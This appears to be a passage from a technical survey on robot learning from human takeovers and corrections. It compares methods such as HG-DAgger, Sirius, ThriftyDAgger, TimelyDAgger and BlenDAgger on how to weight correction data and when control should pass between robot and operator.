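HG-DAgger's steering was also 21.1% closer to human steering than DAgger's, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of on-vehicle data limits the statistical significance of these results, and treat the results mainly as a sign that the method deserves more real-world testing. The reported rates imply that each policy drove only about a kilometer. A policy that averages one collision per kilometer would complete a kilometer without a collision about 37% of the time, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be due to chance. The six departures under behavior cloning are harder to attribute to chance.

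The simulations give better support. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, and DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learned policy was in control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the lag the person felt made their labels worse.

### How much a correction should count

Engineers must decide how much weight to give the recordings. HG-DAgger trains on the person's steps and discards the robot's. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy trained without the robot's steps can drift from the old one and make new mistakes in situations where nobody corrected the robot.

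*Intervention weighted regression* keeps both the robot's steps and the human's, and draws half of every training batch from each. If a dataset has 900 robot steps and 100 human ones, each human step counts nine times as much as each robot step. The method emphasizes the human steps because people tend to take over at bottlenecks, such as putting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works.

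They tested this in simulation with operators who watched the robot in a web browser and steered it by moving a smartphone. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and did three rounds of takeovers, each adding about a third as many human steps as the original dataset contained. For comparison, operators also collected the same number of steps in new full demonstrations.

| Method | Threading a rod through a ring | Making coffee |
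|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

HG-DAgger did slightly worse than ordinary demonstrations on one task and slightly better on the other, so takeovers were clearly a better use of the operators' time only after the researchers changed the training. Intervention weighted regression reached 87.3% and 85.6% when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, almost the same as with its own data, so most of the gain came from how the researchers used the recordings. The policies received the exact positions of all objects, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

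### Which of the robot's own steps to keep

Keeping all of the robot's steps means keeping the ones that led to the takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, deal with this in a system called Sirius. It sorts each step into one of four classes: demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot steps, and *pre-interventions*, the robot's last 15 steps before a takeover. Fifteen steps took about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. The weight of a step in class c is

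w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's actual share of the data and P*(c) is the share the engineers want it to have. Sirius sets P* to one half for interventions and zero for pre-interventions, leaves demonstrations at their actual share, and gives ordinary robot steps the rest. For example:

| Class | Actual share | Desired share | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
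| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Ordinary robot steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Pre-interventions | 5% | 0% | 0 |

When Liu and colleagues varied the share of interventions, the policy did best when that share was one half. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and a larger one makes the data too uniform. Removing the special treatment of any one class also made the policy worse. They report that Sirius raised success by 8% in simulation and 27% on a real arm over the best earlier methods. However, only one operator worked on each task, and the two-second window depends on that person's reactions.

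They also looked at which runs to delete when storage fills up. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions first cut one dataset from over 3,000 runs to 500 with no loss of performance, and training converged twice as fast. Deleting the runs with the most interventions first, or the oldest runs first, did worse. Runs with many interventions seem to be more useful for training than runs in which nothing went wrong.

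*ARMADA* (2025) describes a later system that reduced the intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA's rate started higher because the system rewinds the robot after a failure, which left more room for reduction.

There is still no standard way to select and weight the data. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes the winning online entry in a 2026 clothes-folding competition, which gives corrections the highest weight and reduces the weight of the robot's steps to zero over the five seconds before each takeover, a window more than twice as long as Sirius's. *DexHiL* (2026), a method for training a VLA to control a robot hand, also gives interventions extra weight, but keeps only the stretch from the last takeover to the end of the task. The training of *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a VLA for tabletop work, is closer to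 HG-DAgger. It uses only the person's steps from successful runs and gives them the same weight as demonstrations.

Keeping only the person's steps can backfire if they differ from the older data in some irrelevant way. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) used box-folding demonstrations recorded inside a cage and corrections recorded without one. A policy trained on the corrections alone could use such differences as a cue for how to act, and it got worse. The paper's solution is to record the whole run, including the parts the robot did by itself, so that the same background appears with both kinds of behavior.

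### Teaching recovery separately

A person who takes over usually continues the task from whatever awkward position the robot is in. If the robot is holding a mug crooked, she levels it in the air and carries on. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead requires every takeover to contain a *recovery* followed by a *correction*. In the recovery, she returns the robot to a situation it knows, here by setting the mug back on the table and letting go. In the correction, she grips the handle properly.

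The reasoning is that recovery is easier to learn. Hanging a shirt requires getting the hanger into the collar precisely, but the robot can back out to many acceptable positions. A policy that can back out can try again, and if each attempt independently succeeds half the time, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of success. Retrying only works when a failed attempt does no lasting damage, so it helps with a crooked grip but not with spilled coffee.

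Their other rule is to stop the run as soon as the takeover ends. Otherwise the later steps of the task would start from situations that the person helped to create, which the policy may never reach on its own. In a simulated assembly task, stopping early gave better results than letting the robot continue, for the same amount of human effort.

For training, Hu and colleagues keep the recoveries, the corrections and any run that the robot finished without help. They drop the robot's own steps from every run with a takeover. They also overlay the operators' camera view with a heat map of where the grippers had been in the original demonstrations, so that the operators can see where to return the robot.

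Their two-armed robot hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two laboratories' setups were similar but not identical, so this comparison is rough. In their own laboratory, the method also consistently beat HG-DAgger on three real tasks with the same amount of human data. Ordinary demonstrations contain little recovery. Only 3.68% of episodes in a sample from DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, had any.

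In the simulated task, successful runs took longer than those of policies trained with HG-DAgger or on demonstrations alone, because the robot sometimes backed out and tried again.

### Retraining the policy or adding a small one beside it

Retraining changes the whole network, so it can damage skills that the policy already had. In an experiment in *BEE* (2026), a VLA's success rate at charging a phone fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the researchers retrained it with DAgger on an operator's corrections. They collected few new runs compared with the hundreds of demonstrations behind the original policy, and they were testing DAgger as a rival to their own method. Still, the result shows that sensible-looking corrections can make a good policy worse.

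One alternative is to freeze the original policy and train a small *residual policy* that adjusts its output. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), the robot's action is

a = a_base + g · r

where a_base is the frozen policy's action, r is the learned adjustment, and g is a switch that is either 0 or 1. The person doesn't replace the robot's action. She uses a handheld controller to add to it, and the system learns both the adjustment and when to apply it, so the frozen policy acts alone wherever she had no reason to step in.

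*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes how the same recordings can be used for either approach. HG-DAgger trains a policy to produce the whole corrected action, while a residual policy learns only the difference between that action and the original one. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) gives another reason to prefer small adjustments. A takeover often changes the robot's state abruptly, so the recording starts to include situations unlike any the policy reaches by itself.

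A residual policy can't do much to improve a base policy that rarely succeeds. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) recommends collecting corrections only once the base policy succeeds 10% to 20% of the time.

*FlowDAgger* (2026) describes a way to steer a large policy without changing it or adding to its output. Many recent policies produce a movement by transforming random noise step by step. The method works backward from the person's correction to the noise that would have produced it, then trains a small network to choose that noise. A handful of interventions was enough to improve several kinds of policy. Presumably, the method works only if the frozen policy can already produce the right movement from some noise.

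Small correcting policies therefore seem best when the base policy is nearly right and corrections are few. With many corrections from many robots, retraining the whole network can work very well.

### Corrections from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes using HG-DAgger on a much larger scale. Two-armed robots learned five tasks, including folding a T-shirt, assembling a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. For each task, the researchers trained the VLA π0 on demonstrations and then ran HG-DAgger on up to 16 robots at once, all sharing one policy. They later let up to 96 robots learn without takeovers.

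π0 outputs movements in chunks of 30 actions, which take about one second. The researchers had to decide what to do with chunks that are partly the robot's and partly the person's, and they chose a strict rule:

χ_t = m_t × m_(t+1) × … × m_(t+29)

Here m is 1 if a person supplied the action at that step and 0 if the policy did. A chunk is eligible for training only if χ_t is 1, meaning that a person supplied all 30 actions. A chunk that reaches the end of the run can be shorter. A three-second takeover in mid-task contains 90 steps and so has 61 eligible starting points. A mid-task takeover of less than a second has none, so the policy doesn't train on it.

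Three further filters apply. The run must end in success. The first few starting points of each takeover are excluded because people hesitate or jerk the controls when they take over. During training, the system ignores the examples in each batch that the policy predicts worst, because the researchers had noticed that 5% to 10% of samples had unusually high errors. They acknowledge that a high error doesn't prove the person did something wrong, so this filter may also remove some of the most informative corrections.

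They tested each policy 120 times per task on two robots that had not contributed any training data:

| Task | Demonstrations only | HG-DAgger | Then FERT | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
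| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

HG-DAgger more than doubled the average success rate, but it took a lot of human work. The phone-packing data came from 978 successful runs, with people controlling the robot 58.4% of the time. At two to three minutes a run, that is roughly 20 to 30 hours of steering.

HG-DAgger also needed more than one robot. With a single robot, success fell from 63.3% to 1.7% at stool assembly and from 15.8% to 0.8% at phone charging. The researchers suggest that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With four robots, success at stool assembly rose to 80.0%, but with 16 it dropped back to 63.3%. They think the operators may not have been able to watch and correct that many robots well. For the three hardest tasks, the best HG-DAgger policy was trained on combined data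 from fleets of different sizes.

The proposed method, FERT (failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning), starts from the HG-DAgger policy and uses no further takeovers. The robots work by themselves, and people only reset the scene and mark each run as a success or a failure. When a run fails, the system takes about three seconds of observations from just before the end and searches the successful runs for similar moments. It then trains the policy to copy the robots' actions from successful runs, using those moments more often than the rest, and never trains it to copy actions from failed runs. For example, if the lid topples off the phone box in one run, the policy gets more practice on runs in which a robot put the lid on properly.

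FERT's results also depended on fleet size. On phone packing, it raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots, but with only four robots success fell to 50.8%. With 16 robots, FERT reached 86.7% when it searched for similar moments and 64.2% when it drew on successful runs at random.

These results suggest a limit on what takeovers can teach. HG-DAgger's average was almost the same as that of the six people who did the tasks by teleoperation, although it beat them on three tasks and trailed on two. Much of the further improvement came from the robots' own successes, which people only judged. The results don't show that robots can do without takeovers, since FERT began with a policy that already succeeded in 81.0% of trials thanks to them.

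## Choosing when and how control changes hands

In *human-gated* takeover, as in HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over, so someone has to watch the robot constantly, even through long stretches when it does well. In *robot-gated* takeover, the robot estimates whether it needs help and calls a person, who can do other work in between. But the robot may miss a failure that a person watching would have seen, or call for help when it doesn't need any. Gao and colleagues treat who decides, when to request help and how to weight the data as separate choices, so a robot-gated system can use any of the weighting schemes that human-gated systems use.

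Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person with a formula:

burden = C × (L + I)

C is the average number of takeovers per run, and I is the average number of steps the person steers in each. L is the number of steps she loses each time control passes to her and back, for example while she puts down her other work and finds out what the robot is doing.

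A few long takeovers can be less work than many short ones because each interruption adds a burden L, measured in steps. In a simulated task where a robot arm threads a ring over a cylinder, an older robot-gated method called SafeDAgger requested 3.89 takeovers per run, with 19.8 steps of human steering in total. ThriftyDAgger requested 0.88, with 43.6 steps of steering. The burdens are 3.89L + 19.8 and 0.88L + 43.6, so ThriftyDAgger is less work for the person when L is more than about 8. The formula leaves out time spent watching, so it understates the burden of human-gated methods.

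### How a robot can tell that it needs help

One signal is disagreement among copies of the policy, as in HG-DAgger's measure of doubt. ThriftyDAgger trains each copy on a different random sample of the demonstrations and uses their disagreement to measure *novelty*, meaning how unfamiliar the situation is.

SafeDAgger instead predicts how far the robot's action would be from the person's. Hoque and colleagues object that the same distance matters more in some situations than in others. A two-centimeter error is harmless while the arm moves through open air, but it ruins a grasp. Measuring novelty can also miss risky moments. Every demonstration includes the gripper closing on the mug's handle, so the situation is familiar, even though small errors do the most harm there.

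ThriftyDAgger therefore combines novelty with an estimate of the chance of success. A separate network learns a value Q for each situation and action, using this training target:

target = 1 if the robot has reached the goal, otherwise γ × Q(next situation, next action)

γ is a number slightly below 1, so Q is close to 1 near a likely success and falls as success becomes less likely or further away. Risk is 1 − Q. If γ is 0.99, a robot that is 20 steps from certain success has a Q of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and a risk of 0.18. A robot that will never succeed has a risk of 1.

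The robot asks the person to take over when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when its policy would act nearly as the person is acting and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. With a single risk threshold, control could switch back and forth whenever the risk hovered near it.

Engineers choose a target rate for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the system sets each calling threshold at the value that only 1% of the situations visited so far have exceeded. In the ring task, novelty triggered a takeover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The total was nearly twice the target because the 1% rate applies to each signal separately.

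After training, Hoque and colleagues ran each policy 100 times without help:

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No takeovers | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24 |
| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer takeovers) | Robot | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Robot | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Robot | 49 |
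| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 |

The person steered for about twice as many steps per run with ThriftyDAgger as with HG-DAgger, so some of ThriftyDAgger's gain may come from extra data and not from better-chosen moments to steer. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to mean much.

The strongest evidence about the burden of watching robots comes from a study in which ten people each looked after three simulated robots. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots. Even so, the robots completed an average of only 5.1 tasks with HG-DAgger, compared with 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted people 22.1 times, compared with 7.9 for ThriftyDAgger, and its robots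 completed only 3.0 tasks. So letting the robot decide when to request help can also be worse than having a person watch, if its requests are poorly chosen.

### Missed and needless requests

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, counted such errors. Their two-armed robot had to open a lidded box. For each method, they moved the box 5 cm in ten runs so that the grasp would fail, and left it alone in another ten.

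| Method | Failures that led to a timely request | Normal runs with a needless request |
|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger (novelty) | 80% | 90% |
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 0% |

LazyDAgger also never returned control after a valid takeover, because the policy and the operator continued to disagree during the recovery. AutoIntervene stores moments from successful runs. It calls the operator when the camera images match none of those moments well, or when the policy proposes a movement unlike those that worked in similar moments. It uses separate thresholds for taking and returning control. The test covered one step of one task, and Tang and Zhi implemented the rival methods themselves, so AutoIntervene probably won't score perfectly everywhere.

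The researchers also compared automatic switching with an operator who chose when to take control and when to return it. Over seven real tasks and two rounds of retraining, average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% with automatic switching and to 68.6% with manual switching. The operator spent an average of 122.9 seconds in control per task with automatic switching, compared with 179.9 with manual switching. The researchers' explanation is that people give control back late, so the recordings include stretches that the robot already handles well. Manual switching did slightly better on two tasks, folding a towel and passing a wooden potato from hand to hand.

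When the signal comes from the policy itself, its threshold can also go out of date every time engineers retrain the policy. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this with a separate model that uses the camera video to estimate how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for help when the estimate drops sharply, as when an object slips from the gripper, or stops rising for a while, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

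On four real tasks, policies trained this way for two rounds succeeded in 64% of runs on average, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger, which often called for help during runs that were going well. But the estimate stalls or falls only after something has gone wrong, and Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the robot may keep failing to grasp an object for several seconds before it calls for help. They consider the method a poor fit for high-risk settings or for failures that are hard to undo.

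### Sharing a few people among many robots

With a large fleet, several robots may need help at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has each robot compute a priority score at every time step. A free person goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if people are free. Once someone starts helping a robot, she stays for a minimum number of steps so that she doesn't switch between robots too often.

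The proposed scoring rule gives top priority to robots that can't continue, such as one that has fallen over. It then ranks robots in situations where copies of the policy disagree, followed by robots that are likely to get stuck soon. Suppose two people look after five robots. One robot has dropped its mug, one is in an unfamiliar situation where the copies disagree, one is about to drop its mug, and two are doing fine. The first two get help, and the third may well drop its mug before anyone is free. Early in training, though, the rule leaves stuck robots idle for a while, because a weak policy would soon get stuck again and people's time is better spent on steering, which produces training data.

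In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this rule completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three environments, and its performance relative to the human time spent (return on human effort) was up to 8.8 times as high. The supervisors were fully trained software agents, not people. They all acted alike, and they moved between robots without delay, so L in the burden formula was zero.

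When two people used the internet to help four real robot arms push cubes, the same rule came out only slightly ahead. The researchers note a problem with using disagreement as a signal. A person may push a cube along either of two equally good routes, so a policy trained on her choices will look uncertain even when it needs no help.

### What a recording contains depends on when it starts

Suppose a robot picks up and carries a mug well, but fails to put it on a coaster that someone has moved. If a person takes over at the start, most of the recording shows her reaching, gripping and lifting, which the robot can already do. If she waits until the mug has hit the edge of the coaster, the recording starts with her backing it off, so the robot gets an example of recovering from the mistake but not of approaching the coaster properly.

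In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulated task where a robot opens a drawer and then grasps an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. They started the takeover at six fixed steps and trained copies of the same policy on equal amounts of data from each. The policy trained on takeovers that began immediately succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% for the one trained on takeovers that began at step 80.

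Their method tries to find the right moment automatically. A VLA has one part that interprets images and words and another that generates movements, and the trigger monitors the numbers passed between them. The reasoning is that the camera images may look unusual long before the robot needs help, while odd movements may show up only after a mistake. The researchers collect these numbers from the demonstrations and use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which they mainly vary. The alarm score is

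score = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖

where z is the current set of numbers, μ is their average over the demonstrations, and P keeps only the part that lies along the main directions. The score is therefore the size of whatever the demonstrations' usual variation can't account for. To set the first threshold, they take the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and choose a high quantile of those values.

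After each takeover, the system adjusts the threshold according to what the person did first:

new threshold = old threshold × exp(−βy)

If she began by undoing the robot's last movement, the call came too late, so y is 1 and the threshold falls. If she undid nothing and the policy would have moved almost exactly as she did, the call came too early, so y is −1 and the threshold rises. Otherwise y is 0. With β = 0.1, a threshold of 5.00 would fall to 4.52 after a late call or rise to 5.53 after an early one.

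The researchers tested the method on 11 simulated tasks in which they had changed an object's position, angle or identity since the original training. They used three VLAs, for 15 combinations of task and model in all, and TimelyDAgger produced the highest success rate in 13. Averaged over the 11 tasks with π0.5, the one model they tested on every task, the results were:

| Source of the new training data | Average success |
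|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 46% |
| Simulated human-gated takeovers | 46% |
| Diff-DAgger (robot-gated, based on the policy's own uncertainty) | 52% |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% |

In these simulations, a program that could complete each task did the steering instead of a person, and the "human-gated" takeovers began when a fixed rule detected a failure. The comparison therefore shows that TimelyDAgger beats a supervisor who always waits for a failure. A person who could see trouble coming might do better than that rule.

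The real-robot task had three stages: picking up a cable, passing it from one gripper to the other, and plugging the connector into a board. The researchers moved the board to two new positions, so the policy mainly needed to learn the last stage. With the same small number of human actions, TimelyDAgger did best at both positions, followed by human-gated takeovers and then full demonstrations. Full demonstrations used many of those actions to pick up and pass the cable, while late takeovers used them to realign the connector after a failed attempt. These results are weaker evidence than the simulations because they come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method.

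### When the supervisor waits too long

Real supervisors often intervene late. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that eight people supervising simulated robots tended to step in once progress had stalled. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, list several reasons for delay. A supervisor may be distracted, may not see a small error until it has built up, or may wait to see whether the robot recovers by itself. She may also wait longer as the policy improves and she trusts it more.

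In their model, the supervisor assigns a cost c* to each of the robot's actions and takes over when the total over a recent window exceeds her tolerance α:

c*(t − w) + … + c*(t) > α

Suppose the window is about 30 steps and a drifting car adds 0.15 to the total at each step. An attentive supervisor with α = 1 takes over at the seventh step, and a distracted one with α = 3 at the 21st. If the car adds only 0.05 per step, the total never gets much above 1.5, so the distracted supervisor never steps in. But a single very bad action can exceed α by itself, so even the distracted supervisor reacts to an emergency.

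The robot doesn't know c*, so Zhu and colleagues train a network to estimate it by comparing stretches of driving. Suppose stretch A ended in a takeover, stretch B didn't, and the supervisor's tolerance was at least as high during A as during B. The cost of A was then above her tolerance at that time, and the cost of B was at or below a tolerance no higher than that. A must therefore have cost more than B, even though nobody knows which of A's actions were to blame. The network learns costs that agree with many such comparisons:

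P(A costs more than B) = exp(cost of A) / (exp(cost of A) + exp(cost of B))

It also trains on the supervisor's actions with random noise added, using the size of the noise as the correct cost. The policy then learns to copy her actions where she steered and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

This requires a rough idea of her tolerance at each takeover, so the researchers asked her to rate how late she had taken over, on a scale from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had already crashed, or she couldn't prevent the crash).

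Human supervisors provided the takeovers in three simulated driving tasks. The researchers told them to wait longer as training went on, but also saw them react late without meaning to. The table shows how often runs ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Task | HG-DAgger | With the learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
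| Left turn at an intersection | 45% | 40% |

On the highway, the car also traveled 82% farther, at a slightly lower speed. Some of that gain came from extra runs that nobody supervised. Without them, 50% of highway runs ended early. When the researchers replaced her ratings with the delay they had asked for, the figure was 58%, so the method depends on people judging their lateness reasonably well.

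A separate experiment measured the harm from delay itself. The task was to control a simulated humanoid body, which is too hard for a person to steer, so a trained policy acted as the supervisor and a formula decided when it stepped in. HG-DAgger received the same amount of expert data each time, with different average delays:

| Delay | Average reward | Early endings (the paper's measure) |
|---|---|---|
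| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

In the humanoid experiment, where the delay started when errors began to build up, high delay cut the reward by about 20% and roughly tripled the early endings. In the drawer experiment, waiting until step 80 was better than taking over immediately, because the robot could do the first part of the task by itself and an immediate takeover used data on things it already knew. Both results favor taking over just as the robot reaches the part it can't do.

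### Rewinding, aligning and fading in

People can rarely hit that moment exactly, partly because of their reaction times. One remedy is to return the robot to an earlier position. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that always stores its positions from the last five seconds. When the operator sees a failure coming, she picks a point within those five seconds and the robot moves back to it. She can then record a correction that starts before the problem, even if she noticed it late.

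Before taking over, the operator has to match the robot's pose. The robot's hands have 20 joints each, and she controls them with sensor gloves. Suppose one of the robot's fingers is bent by 40 degrees and hers by 10. If control switched instantly, the robot's finger would jerk open, and the robot might drop whatever it was holding. The recording would also begin with her lining up her hand, and the policy would learn that movement as if it were part of the correction. The interface therefore shows her pose next to the robot's so that she can match it.

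The robot then fades her control in over two seconds:

command = (1 − s/2) × last command before takeover + (s/2) × her command

where s is the number of seconds since the takeover began. The robot receives 30 commands a second, so the 30-degree difference is spread over 60 commands, at half a degree each. During the fade, the system records her own command instead of the blended one.

The researchers trained policies for five tasks with a marker pen. On the four that allowed takeovers, policies trained with corrections did better than policies trained on the same number of episodes, all full demonstrations. Success at passing the marker from one hand to the other rose from 10% to 65% after 50 corrections, but only to 70% after 50 more. Corrections took about 3.9 hours of work per 100 episodes, compared with 2.0 for full demonstrations, so the advantage of corrections would be smaller if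 the policies were compared at equal hours of work.

The fifth task was to turn the marker around within one hand. The researchers couldn't use takeovers for this task because rewinding would move the robot's fingers back but not the marker. Rewinding works best when the objects haven't moved much.

Some hardware makes the alignment step unnecessary. In Tang and Zhi's setup, the operator holds a pair of matching arms that move with the robot's arms while the policy is in control, so her hands are already in the right place when she takes over.

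### Mixing the person's actions with the robot's

A fade makes the start of a takeover gentler, but the person still ends up with full control. In *BlenDAgger*, the robot carries out a mixture of her action and its own for as long as she is correcting it:

action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, calculate the robot's share α from how similar the two actions are (S), how confident the policy is (C), and how hard she pushes the controls (M):

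α = f(S) × f(C), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(x − M − 0.5)))

Suppose S and C are both 0.9. If she pushes gently, with M = 0.3, each f is about 0.73 and the robot's share is 53%. Its share drops to almost nothing if she pushes as hard as she can, with M = 1, or if she pushes gently against the policy's direction. The system calculates separate shares for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so she can correct the height of a mug while the robot mostly handles the rest. It also smooths α over time.

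One concern behind HG-DAgger was that people experience shared control as lag. Smith and colleagues measured the time until the robot moved roughly as the person commanded. It was 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger, 0.20 with their formula, and 1.15 with a fixed half-and-half mix, so the formula removes most of the lag. But in a simulated coffee-making task, even the fixed mix trained a better policy than HG-DAgger, with 15% success against 5% after three rounds.

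After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the policies trained on blended data did better on both real tasks:

| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a cupboard | 40% | 70% |
| Scooping almonds into a bag | 15% | 50% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs. In simulation, BlenDAgger also did better at making coffee (27% against 19%) and thawing food in a microwave (12% against 5%), but both methods leveled off at around 90% on a simple pick-and-place task.

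One likely reason for the gains is that the jumps in the robot's commands at the start and end of a correction were 57% smaller. The corrected movements were also 14% closer to ones already in the training data. BlenDAgger trains on the blended action, whereas the system with the two-second fade records the person's own command. When the researchers trained on only the person's part of the blended action, the coffee-making policy did worse (23% after three rounds, compared with 27%).

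Fourteen people with little robot experience also tried both methods on the real tasks. They finished faster and spent fewer steps intervening with BlenDAgger, but the study found no clear difference in how hard the work felt. Policies trained on their corrections improved less than those trained on the researchers' corrections. In the almond task, their HG-DAgger corrections made the policy worse, with no full successes in either round, while their BlenDAgger corrections still improved it.

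## Learning from the fact that someone intervened

A person who takes over from a robot shows it what to do next and reveals that she objected to what it was doing before. HG-DAgger learns only from her actions. Sirius makes some use of her decision to step in by giving the robot's last 15 steps before a takeover no weight in training. That stops the policy from copying those steps but doesn't teach it to avoid them.

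Other methods turn the person's decision to intervene into a score. Each must estimate which of the robot's steps the person objected to, which requires an assumption about why people intervene.

### Three ways to score the same run

Suppose an arm carries a mug to a coaster in ten steps. It does well for four steps, but its wrist starts to turn at step five, and by the end of step six the coffee is close to the rim. A person takes over at step seven, levels the mug over three steps and hands control back. The robot puts the mug down at step ten.

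Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Interventions* that a supervisor gives feedback even when she does nothing, because she would have stepped in if the robot had been doing badly. In their method, *expert intervention learning*, the robot learns a value for each action in each situation, which estimates how well things will go from there. Training pushes the values of actions she allowed to the good side of a threshold, and the values of the last few actions before she took over to the bad side. While she is steering, her action has to get a better value than any alternative. In simulated and real driving tasks, the robot learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control (a few hundred samples).

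*RLIF* (2023) uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot tries things out and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Engineers normally have to supply the reward, but *RLIF* gets it from a supervisor's decisions about when to intervene. The robot's last step before a takeover earns −1, and every other step earns 0. Training passes the penalty back to earlier steps with a discount. If the discount is 0.9 per step and the supervisor takes over after step six, step six has a value of −1, step five −0.9, and step one −0.59. The first four steps get some of the blame even if they were good, but in other runs they will lead to no takeover, and their values will recover. The robot doesn't have to copy the supervisor, so she can be a poor operator as long as she notices when things go wrong.

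*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a robot's policy without a reward. While a person steers, the policy keeps proposing actions that the robot doesn't carry out. At each of these steps, the method gives a high value to the person's action and a low value to the policy's proposal. Training then spreads these values to the steps where the person wasn't steering. People used the method to teach policies several control tasks, including driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

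With HG-DAgger for comparison, and a two-step window for expert intervention learning, the ten steps come out like this:

| Method | Steps 1–4 (robot, good) | Steps 5–6 (robot, tilting) | Steps 7–9 (person) | Step 10 (robot, good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Ignored | Copied | Ignored |
| Expert intervention learning | Good enough | Bad | Best available | Good enough |
| RLIF | 0 | 0, then −1 | 0 | 0 |
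| Proxy value propagation | No label | No label | Hers high, robot's low | No label |

Proxy value propagation teaches the robot that continuing to tilt at step seven would have been wrong, but it doesn't put a low label on the tilting before that. The robot may even come to value step six highly, because that step leads to a situation where it knows a good action.

### When the person had another reason

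Expert intervention learning goes wrong when a person's failure to intervene doesn't mean approval. Suppose the person is reading a message and takes over at step nine instead of step seven. The robot then learns that steps seven and eight, the two before the takeover, were bad, and that steps five and six, where the trouble started, were good enough. Zhu and colleagues designed their method for late supervisors to address this problem.

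RLIF tolerates a short delay better, since the penalty spreads backward anyway, but it needs takeovers to follow bad steps more often than good ones. If the supervisor takes over at step seven because she wants the coaster for another cup, the robot gets −1 for a step that was fine. A few such takeovers will average out over many runs, but habitual ones won't. For example, a nervous supervisor who takes over whenever the arm moves fast will teach it to move slowly, even if its speed was harmless.

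Proxy value propagation depends on the person's action being better than the robot action it replaced, and often it isn't. In *Q-OIL*'s study of eight people supervising simulated robots, the person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by a reference score for each task. All eight people had experience with teleoperation, so inexperience doesn't explain these rates. Labels based on those corrections would often have ranked the two actions wrongly. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as loose guidance and doesn't require the policy to match them.

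The methods that penalize the last few steps before a takeover also assume that the mistake was recent. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, at the wrong angle and then struggles to fit it into the espresso machine. A supervisor would probably take over during the insertion, and these methods would then penalize the insertion instead of the grip.

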